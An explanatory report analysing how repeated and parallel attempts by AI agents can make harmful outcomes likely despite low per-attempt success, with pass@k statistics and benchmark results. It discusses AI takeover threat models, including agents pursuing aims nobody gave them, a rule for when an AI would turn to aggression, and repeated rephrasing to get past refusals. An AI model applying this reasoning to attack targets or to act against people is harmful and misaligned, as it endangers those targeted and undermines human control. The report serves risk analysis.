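# When one success is enough: repeated and parallel attempts by AI agents at harmful outcomes

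## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, works towards a goal over many steps. It calls a tool, reads the result, chooses its next action, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. How reliable an agent has to be depends on whether every attempt must succeed or only one. Suppose a company gives an agent a thousand invoices to pay, each of which must go to the right supplier for the right sum. An agent that handles 99.9% of invoices correctly has only a 37% chance of getting all thousand right. Now suppose someone wants an agent to break into any one of a thousand computer systems. If the agent has a 0.1% chance against each system, and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

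A general argument about the dangers of AI rests on this contrast. Much useful work resembles the invoices, but some serious harms resemble the break-in, so an agent that is too unreliable to employ can still be dangerous.

In this report, an attempt is one try by one agent at a stated outcome, ending in success, failure or interruption. Engineers who test agents usually call this a trial or a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the outcome of a trial from the agent's account of it. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Agents behave differently from run to run on the same task, so testers estimate p by running the task many times.

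Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The two are equal for a single attempt, and the difference between them grows with k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

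Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and pass^k to Yao and colleagues, and show how to estimate both from a fixed set of runs. If an agent makes m runs at a task and c of them succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take ten runs with three successes. They form 45 possible pairs, of which 21 contain two failures and three contain two successes, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

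For a benchmark, testers average these figures over all its tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding model, DeepSWE-preview, ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, five independent runs would have solved about 88% of tasks at least once and under 1% all five times. The measured figures are closer together because the model solves some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever, and retries don't help with tasks it cannot do at all.

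### The objection from compounding errors

One reason to doubt that agents can do great harm is that errors compound. If a job has 20 necessary steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the job with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. An employee who completed so few jobs would be too unreliable to keep. Anthropic's guide makes the same point about ordinary work, where agents act over many turns and change things as they go, so their mistakes "can propagate and compound". On this argument, such an agent is no threat, because a serious crime takes many more than 20 steps.

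The 12% is a rough estimate. Real agents often notice and repair mistakes, which raises the figure, but sometimes an early mistake spoils everything after it, which lowers it. The argument from repeated attempts holds even if the 12% is correct. Compounding applies within a single attempt, where every step must go right, but the harm occurs if any one attempt succeeds. An agent that has a 12% chance of success per attempt and is free to start again will need about eight attempts, on average, to succeed once.

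Repetition does not fully answer the objection. If the job takes 200 steps at the same 90% success rate per step, the chance of finishing falls to about one in 1.4 billion. An agent could in principle keep starting again, but almost no one could afford 1.4 billion attempts. Whether repeated attempts can make up for the compounding risk of failure therefore depends on how small p is and how much each attempt costs.

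### Four premises, and the replies to them

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An attempt is cheap compared with what success is worth to whoever makes it.
2. The attempt can be repeated, each time with a fresh chance of success.
3. A failure does not end the series.
4. One success completes the harm.

If all four premises hold and p is not extremely small, a low success rate delays the harm and increases the resources needed to cause it, but does not prevent it. The premises concern the agent's situation more than its skill, so they can hold when an agent attacks one target and fail when the same agent attacks another. Each premise can also hold to a greater or lesser degree.

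Most replies to the argument dispute only one of its premises. Someone who points out that a weapons programme needs laboratories, materials and trained staff is disputing the premise that attempts take few resources. Defenders can also deliberately make attempts take more time and effort. CS 161's *Security Principles*, part of a university textbook on computer security, gives the example of safes, which makers rate by how long they resist a break-in. A safe that resists common tools for 15 minutes costs around $3,000, while one that resists tools, a cutting torch and a little explosive for an hour can cost upwards of $50,000. Both can be broken into, but a buyer who pays more makes each attempt longer and harder.

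A critic can object that later attempts are not really new chances to succeed. If an agent fails because it lacks some knowledge, a thousand copies of it will fail for the same reason. Other attempts depend on an opportunity that comes only once, or on a weakness that the target's owner fixes after the first attempt.

Work in computer security has challenged the premise that failure does not end the series. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) accepted that an intruder needs only one victim to get into an organisation, but argued that the organisation needs to detect only one trace of the intruder to begin its response, and that an intruder who spreads to more machines leaves more traces. Detection can therefore end a series long before success became likely. The reply is weaker in practice because, as Bejtlich added, detection depends on how much of the network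 the security team can see, which is often outside the team's control.

The premise that one success completes the harm depends on what counts as success. The conference talk *Five Lies & a Truth* objects that the security version of the argument covers only the point of entry, which is a small part of what an attacker has to do. An intruder who is inside a network still has to find something worth stealing and get away with it. The premise holds if an attempt counts as successful only when the theft is complete, but then p is the chance of getting through all the stages, which is smaller. The premise also depends on what kind of harm is meant. One-off events, such as a theft of data or an explosion, are complete once they have happened, but sustained states, such as a group of agents running outside human control, last only while something keeps them going. The first success only begins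 a sustained state, and the agents, rather than the defenders, then have to succeed every day to maintain it.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the idea is a threat by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 a bomb exploded at the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for the Conservative Party conference. It killed five people and injured more than 30, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Thatcher survived, though the blast damaged her rooms, according to Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*. The IRA claimed the attack later that morning. The Journal, an Irish news site, quotes the threat: "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always".

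The IRA example fits the four premises poorly. An attack on a head of government was neither cheap nor easy to repeat, and the IRA never killed Thatcher. The example also shows that whether an attempt counts as a success depends on the stated outcome. The IRA called itself "unlucky" that day because Thatcher survived, although the bomb killed five people.

In computer security's version, which *Five Lies & a Truth* calls an old saying, attackers have to be right once and defenders every time. It is hard to establish whether security people took it from the IRA, but the reasoning behind it was familiar by 1991, when the National Academies' *Concepts of Information Security* told planners to base their assessment of threats on a real adversary and not on "a probabilistic model of nature". Unlike a natural hazard, an adversary can look for the weakest point and try again after failing.

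*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, combines the two histories in a worked example. A large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the IRA, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends it with 10 million hours a year. In the first year, Paddy finds about one bug and Brian finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what the stated rates imply. The corrected figures favour Paddy even more.) Brian probably loses despite having ten thousand times as many testing hours, because different testers find different bugs.

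Anderson also noted two ways this reasoning could fail. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so Paddy would need about 100 volunteers, and copies of an AI agent would fill that role. Or a single improvement, such as a new compiler, might remove half of the serious bugs at once. Such a fix makes repetition less useful to an attacker because many future attempts would fail for the same reason.

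The saying has become a planning rule in teaching. CS 161 students are taught to assume a persistent attacker who will try an attack a million times if it works one time in a million. This is prudent advice for defenders, but it isn't evidence of how many attempts real attackers make. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* later applied the reasoning to AI. It argues that attackers have a structural advantage because they need only one open path, while defenders must block every path. It adds that the advantage could pass to defenders who use AI to reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

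In writing about AI catastrophe, the idea arose differently, in reply to critics who objected that the usual story needs a whole series of events: a system escapes from its developers, then grows powerful, and does so too quickly for anyone to stop it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) answered that several routes lead to the same end and each is sufficient by itself, so blocking one is not enough. Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, developed the point at length. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions to hold together, which makes the disaster no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition.

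Sotala's alternatives are mostly different routes. An AI might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might stay confined but still be in control because people follow its advice so faithfully. The argument about repeated attempts concerns many tries along one route, any of which might succeed. One scenario in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) combines the two. In it, many AI systems turn against people despite poor odds because each judges that a rival may soon overtake it, and some do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them.

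### Who makes the attempts

The arithmetic so far is the same whether a person told the agent to do harm or the agent was pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, but the number of attempts differs. A criminal with $10,000 to spend, at $10 per attempt, can make a thousand attempts, choose the targets and start again after each failure. An agent acting on its own aims gets its opportunities from the ordinary work that people give it. Suppose a model handles 100 million sessions and makes a harmful attempt in one out of every ten million, for a total of ten attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the criminal is almost certain to succeed at least once, while the chance across the model's ten attempts is a little under 10%. These figures are invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, so the number of attempts needs its own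 estimate.

An agent with its own aims may also decline to try when its chances are poor. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish version of the chapter, gives a simple rule taken from Carl Shulman. A rational AI turns to aggression if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its estimate of the chance of success and U is the value it expects from each result. Let success be worth 100 to it, cooperation 10 and failure nothing. It will then act on any chance above 10%. If people retaliate, so that failure is worth −50, it needs better than 40%. For such an agent a low success rate reduces the number of attempts as well as the yield of each, and the argument from repetition is correspondingly weaker. It regains strength if the agent expects little from cooperation, as Sotala's desperate systems do, or if the agent simply does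 not calculate this way. Sotala warns against relying on an AI to be rational.

People who direct agents face a similar calculation, and agents change it in their favour. Sotala cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who observed that a human group planning an attack risks its members' lives, whereas an organisation run by software risks only the resources it spends. LoPucki also describes an intermediate case in which a person gives an agent a broad aim, such as maximising profit, and the agent decides by itself to commit a crime. Prosecutors might be able to charge that person with recklessness at most. Although nobody asked for the crime, the number of attempts still depends on the person's budget, because they can keep starting new agents until the money runs out.

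## How small chances of success add up

The easiest way to find the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is to start with the chance that they all fail. An attempt with success rate p fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that their outcomes do not affect one another and share no common cause of failure, these probabilities multiply, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

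pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 299 give a 95% chance. In general, if each attempt has a chance p of success, the number of attempts needed for a chance q of at least one success is k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
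|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 1.0% |

If each attempt has a small chance p of succeeding, an intruder needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. Cutting p to a tenth therefore multiplies the attempts needed by ten. If each attempt costs $10, a defender who reduces the intruder's success rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the cost of a 95% chance from about $3,000 to about $30,000. That would deter a petty thief, but perhaps not someone who expects to steal millions.

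Dependable work requires every attempt to succeed, and the chance of that is p^k for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. An agent needs a success rate of 99.95% per job to have a 95% chance of getting all of 100 jobs right, but only about 3% to have the same chance of getting at least one right.

### Estimating the chances from a limited number of runs

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, devised the pass@k estimator to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one program each, and 70.2% when it could write 100 programs per problem and needed only one to work. To estimate the second figure, called pass@100, they generated 200 programs per problem and calculated what share of all possible selections of 100 contained at least one working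 program. This estimate depends less on luck than generating only 100 programs and checking whether any of them works, which gives a single yes or no for each problem.

The pass@k estimator is 1 minus the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. If an agent succeeds once in 20 runs, half of the possible selections of ten runs include the successful one, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%.

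Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Here the observed rate is 5%, and the formula gives 40%. An example with two runs shows why it is biased. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so the true pass@2 is 75%. The two runs contain no success a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

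In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) supplied the matching estimator for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The estimator is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. In the two-run example, the true pass^2 is 25%. The estimator gives 0%, 0% and 100% for zero, one and two successes, which average 25% when weighted by the probability of each result. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0%, 25% and 100%, which average 37.5%. Using the observed success rate as if it were the true one therefore, on average, underestimates an agent's chance of succeeding at least once and overestimates its chance of succeeding every time.

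Neither estimator works for a k larger than the number of runs. If all the runs fail, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that this does not show that the true chance is zero. An agent with a 1% success rate fails 20 times in a row 82% of the time. A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, and an attacker would need the same number. A test with 20 runs per target therefore cannot rule out success rates that an attacker could exploit by making hundreds of attempts.

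### One target or many

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real targets differ. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every target has a 1% chance of falling to each attempt, or that attempts always succeed against one target in 100 and never against the other 99. A tester who tries many randomly chosen targets once each cannot tell these cases apart, because about 1% of the attempts will succeed in both.

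How much an attacker gains by repeatedly trying one target depends on whether a 1% success rate applies to every target or is an average across weak and strong ones. If every attempt on any target has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts on one target have a 63% chance of at least one success. If attempts always work on one target in 100 and never work on the rest, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target have only a 1% chance, because every attempt repeats the result of the first. The attacker can raise that chance back to 63% by trying 100 randomly chosen targets once each, since each has its own 1% chance of being weak.

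Trying more targets does not raise an agent's chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts would all fail for the same reason. Suppose all the targets run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the agent knows a way through it. Then either every attempt succeeds or none does, so the chance of at least one success is 1% whether the agent tries one target or 100.

| Use of 100 attempts | Every target yields to 1% of attempts | One target in 100 always yields | 1% chance that all targets yield, otherwise none |
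|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on one target | 63% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 on each of 10 targets | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 on each of 100 targets | 63% | 63% | 1% |

These examples mark the limits of what repetition can do against a single target chosen at random. If the average success rate per attempt is p, then pass@k lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. It reaches the upper limit only when all targets are equally hard. Any variation in difficulty lowers it, because more of the successes are then repeats on easy targets, and repeats don't raise pass@k.

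Variation in difficulty between targets has the opposite effect on dependability. It raises pass^k, which ranges from p^k when all targets are equally hard up to a maximum of p. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent with a 20% chance of success on three quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. Applying the formulas to that average gives 88% for pass@5 and 0.5% for pass^5. Applying them to each group of tasks separately and taking the weighted average gives 75% and 8%.

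Whether variation in targets' defences protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants money can try a thousand companies and needs only one to be weak. A spy who wants one particular ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, and if they are good, a thousand attempts may achieve no more than ten.

An attacker also learns about a target by failing against it. Suppose targets vary, with p equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The first attempt on a new target then has a 50% chance of success. After n failures on the same target, the next attempt has a chance of 1/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight failures and 1% after 98. The chance falls because the failures are evidence that the target was hard from the start, so an attacker who is free to choose does better to switch to a new target.

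Real agents fall between the extremes. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance on each task of that length.

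If the agent's chance was 50% on each task in the mixed group, six attempts at every task would raise its success rate from 50% to 66%. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts would have raised the rate to 98%. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs more than half the time. Some of the third of tasks that the agent always failed could therefore well be within reach of an agent that makes a hundred attempts.

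Variation between targets also limits what testers can learn from repeated runs. Suppose they try M targets N times each. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the measured average, as an estimate for targets in general, is

V/M + W/(MN),

where V is the variance of the true success rates across targets and W is the average of p(1 − p). More runs per target shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as if each were a separate task gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

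### What repeated attempts achieve in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of repeated attempts by language models, gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were weak by current standards, but its results show how wrong the simple formula can be. On a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with a single attempt each and 56% at least once in up to 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%.

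Retries could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost under four cents per software fault and solved 29.6% of the faults. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, cost 17 cents and solved 26.7%. Each fault came with automatic tests that identify a correct repair. Without such tests, someone has to pick out the attempt that worked.

The gains were large but far below what the formula predicts from the average success rate. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000 attempts. With a 0.02% chance on every problem, it would have solved 86%. On mathematics problems, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%, but an equal chance on every problem would have brought it to nearly 100%. All eight Pythia models failed all the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.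 Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on too little code, a cause of failure that all attempts would share.

Across most models and tasks, the share of problems solved kept rising with more attempts, but slowly. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially as attempts increase. If 10 attempts cut it to a half, 20 cut it to a quarter and 100 cut it to about a thousandth. Across a whole set of problems, researchers instead found a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by about the same factor.

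*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts, while the average across problems falls more slowly, as a power law. Suppose the problems have success rates per attempt, p, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% of the problems unsolved after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The average falls more slowly because the easy problems are soon solved, and it then depends on an ever smaller group of very hard ones.

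If the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is small, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). When success rates are spread evenly, b = 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. When more of the problems have success rates near zero, b is smaller. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the relation also holds in reverse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies that there are many very hard problems.

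They checked the explanation on 128 of the mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had put to several models repeatedly, in altered forms, to get past the models' refusals. The failure rate on each problem and request fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The exception to the power law, Llama 3 8B, also fits the explanation. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall in its average failure rate, which was faster than any power law.

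Testers can use this to calculate what many more attempts would achieve, by first estimating how success rates vary across problems. In simulated data, this method predicted the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual approach, which extends the measured curve. But the method relies on an assumption about problems so hard that no test run succeeded, and those problems matter most when warning about rare successes.

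More recent tests of agents show the same effects with current models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test called Thinkingbox-Bench from 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunds, changes to hotel bookings and insurance claims. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records through software tools. It succeeds only if the final records are exactly right, with nothing missing or extra. In 30 tasks, its final message must also meet a stated requirement. The researchers tested 18 models 20 times on each task and reset all the records between attempts so that an earlier failure could not affect a later attempt.

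| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0% |

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, solved all but 31 of the tasks at least once, which gives the published pass@20 of 93.89%. Its published pass^20 is 17.60%, higher than the 13.4% in the table, because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. This shortcut overstates dependability by counting a task solved in 19 of 20 runs as 36% of a success. With exactly 20 runs, the unbiased estimator from *τ-bench* counts only the 68 tasks that Kimi-K3 solved every time. Li and colleagues deliberately used the shortcut because the unbiased estimator gives zero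 for every task with even one failure, which makes it hard to distinguish between weaker models.

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have single-run success rates within a percentage point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra's results are more consistent. Of the 507 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 231 on every run and 147 on none, so for most tasks one run was enough to know the result. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks. An employer who needs the same task done correctly every time would therefore do better with GPT-6 Astra, while someone who needs a particular task to work just once would do better with Kimi-K3.

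A model that is worse on a single run can also overtake a better one through repetition. Claude Opus 5 did best on single runs, but Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Kimi-K3, solved more of the tasks at least once in 20 runs. But repetition did not make up for every weakness. If Qwen3.5-9B had had a 5.7% chance on every task, it would have solved about 69% of them at least once, but it solved 29%.

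Other agents, like DeepSWE-preview in its software repairs, have been more consistent than they would be if every task had the same chance of success. In the retail part of *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts. With that chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on about 2% of them, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate software products over many steps, reports an average success rate of 73.8% for Kimi-K3. With equal chances, Kimi-K3 would have succeeded at least once in three attempts (pass@3) on 98% of tasks and all three times (pass^3) on 40%. The measured figures are 87.6% and 58.8%.

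### More attempts or longer ones

All these figures depend on how much an agent may do within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of attempts from the length of each with a measure called pass@(k,T). This is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction, such as searches. Raising T lets the agent build further on what it has already found, instead of starting afresh as it does with each additional attempt.

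Sometimes making more attempts doesn't help because each attempt is too short. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film and read the director's name before it can look up the director. If each attempt starts fresh and allows only one search, a thousand attempts will all stop at the director's name, unless the model happens to know or guess the nationality.

Zhai and colleagues tested a small language model, with and without extra training, on 100 questions of this kind. They ran 64 attempts per question at each of several limits on the number of searches. Allowing a second search improved results greatly, but further searches added little, and most of the improvement then came from extra attempts. With up to five searches per attempt, the model without extra training answered 36% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and 77% at least once in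 64 attempts.

METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a long task. It does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or agents could divide them up. A task is long in METR's sense if each step depends on what earlier steps revealed, as when fixing one fault in a complex system uncovers the next. A search for one weak target among thousands can be split into many short attempts. But getting through a single organisation's defences may require each step to build on the last, in which case many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one.

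Starting over also helps little if the agent does the same thing every time. Much of the variation between attempts arises because language models choose each word or part of a word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because higher temperatures produce more varied programs. Small differences grow as an agent works. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solution strategies. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make every run identical.

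Training can increase or reduce this variety. When Zhai and colleagues trained their model to imitate expert solutions, it tried an average of about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original model. It also answered fewer of the two-step questions at least once, 73 against 77. A version trained by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer, tried about 45 different sequences and answered 81 questions. On a single attempt, this version succeeded slightly less often than the original, 33.5% against 36.3%, so a test with one run per question would have ranked it lower. The evidence that it does better than the original over many attempts is weak, since it answered only five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original answered. The evidence that it does better than the imitating model is firmer, with nine questions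 in its favor and one against.

Trial-and-error training had a different effect on Thinkingbox-Bench. It raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B on single runs from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found no clear difference between the trained and untrained versions at pass@5, and almost none at pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which substantially helps someone who can make only one attempt but adds little for someone who can make 20.

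## How an agent can tell that an attempt has worked

Pass@k counts a success even if nobody knows which attempt worked. Researchers can identify the successful attempt with a benchmark's automatic tests, but outside benchmarks an agent or the person running it needs a success signal, which is evidence that an attempt, or one step of it, has worked.

Someone with many results can use a success signal to pick out one that works, and an agent partway through a long job can use it to keep the steps it has completed and retry only the one that failed.

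### Keeping completed steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. If every error sends it back to the beginning, only one start in 1,048,576 reaches the end. The average start lasts about two steps, so the job takes about 2.1 million step attempts. If the agent can tell at once whether each step has worked and keep the ones that have, each step takes two attempts on average and the whole job takes 40.

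In general, an agent that gets each step right with probability r needs an average of

(1/r^n − 1) / (1 − r)

step attempts to get n steps right in a row, but only n/r if it can retry each step separately. Even a few points at which the agent can save its progress make a large difference.

| What happens after an error | Average step attempts for 20 steps at 50% |
|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the beginning | 2,097,150 |
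| It returns to the last completed block of ten steps | 4,092 |
| It returns to the last completed block of five steps | 248 |
| It retries only the failed step | 40 |

All four figures are for an agent that notices each error immediately. If the agent learns only at the end whether the job has worked, it has to carry out all 20 steps on every try, which adds up to about 21 million step attempts.

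Retrying single steps therefore answers much of the objection that errors compound over a long task. The 200-step job, with a 90% chance of success at each step, would take about 1.4 billion attempts if the agent started over after every failure. If the agent can check each step and save its progress, the job takes only about 222 step attempts.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries.

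Simon's other example shows that a signal of progress is not enough if the progress can be lost. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on when interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch (the formula above gives about 2,000). Tempus knows which parts are in place, but that knowledge is no use once the watch has fallen apart. An agent has the same problem if a laboratory sample spoils before the next step, or if a restart wipes the computer it was working on.

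The signal can be imperfect if the agent can see the final outcome. Suppose that in the 20-step job the agent wrongly accepts 5% of failed steps, and that one failed step spoils the result. The agent then reaches the end after about 38 step attempts, with a 38% chance that every step is correct. If it can see that the job has failed and start again, it needs about 101 step attempts on average, still far fewer than 2.1 million. If it cannot see the final outcome, it will probably stop with a failed job that it believes is finished.

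Signals can also reject good work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) studied systems that score partial solutions and continue only those with high scores. With enough samples, these systems did worse than plain repeated attempts, because faulty scores sometimes made them discard every partial solution that would have led to the right answer.

When no outside check exists, agreement between several agents can sometimes take its place. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent, then asked further agents for the same move until one answer led every other by three votes. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small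 model already far from the best, and made every move correctly.

If all errors produce the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k).

An agent that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors in the whole puzzle, but requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. At r = 50% the formula gives 50% for any lead, so voting could not replace a true signal in the 20-step example. Voting also fails when agents share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found few shared mistakes, and when they ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got none wrong both times. But they had given every agent the correct strategy for the puzzle, and agents that have to find their own could easily agree on a bad one.

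### Picking out a real success

A test that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the results it passes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts, and a test passes every real success but also 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 successes pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only 100 of the 595 results that pass, or about 17%, are real successes.

If the test passes every real success and a share f of failures, the share of accepted results that are real is

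p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the agent's test wrongly accepts a failed attempt with probability f, accepted results are mostly real only if f is smaller than about p. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore needs a much better test than one that often does. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that the share of false results among those accepted rises as a model's ability falls.

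| Success rate per attempt | Test passes 5% of failures | Test passes 1% of failures | Test passes 0.1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% real | 92% real | 99% real |
| 1% | 17% real | 50% real | 91% real |
| 0.1% | 2% real | 9% real | 50% real |

More attempts do not raise these shares. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a real success after N attempts, if someone chooses at random among the accepted results. If a is the chance that an attempt succeeds and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, the chance is

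(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

In the example, a is 1% and s is 5.95%. Ten attempts give a 7.7% chance of choosing a real success, close to the 9.6% chance that at least one attempt has succeeded. With a hundred attempts, the chance of choosing a real success rises to only 17%, although the chance that there is at least one rises to 63%. After a thousand attempts, at least one has almost certainly succeeded, but the chance of choosing a real success is still 17%.

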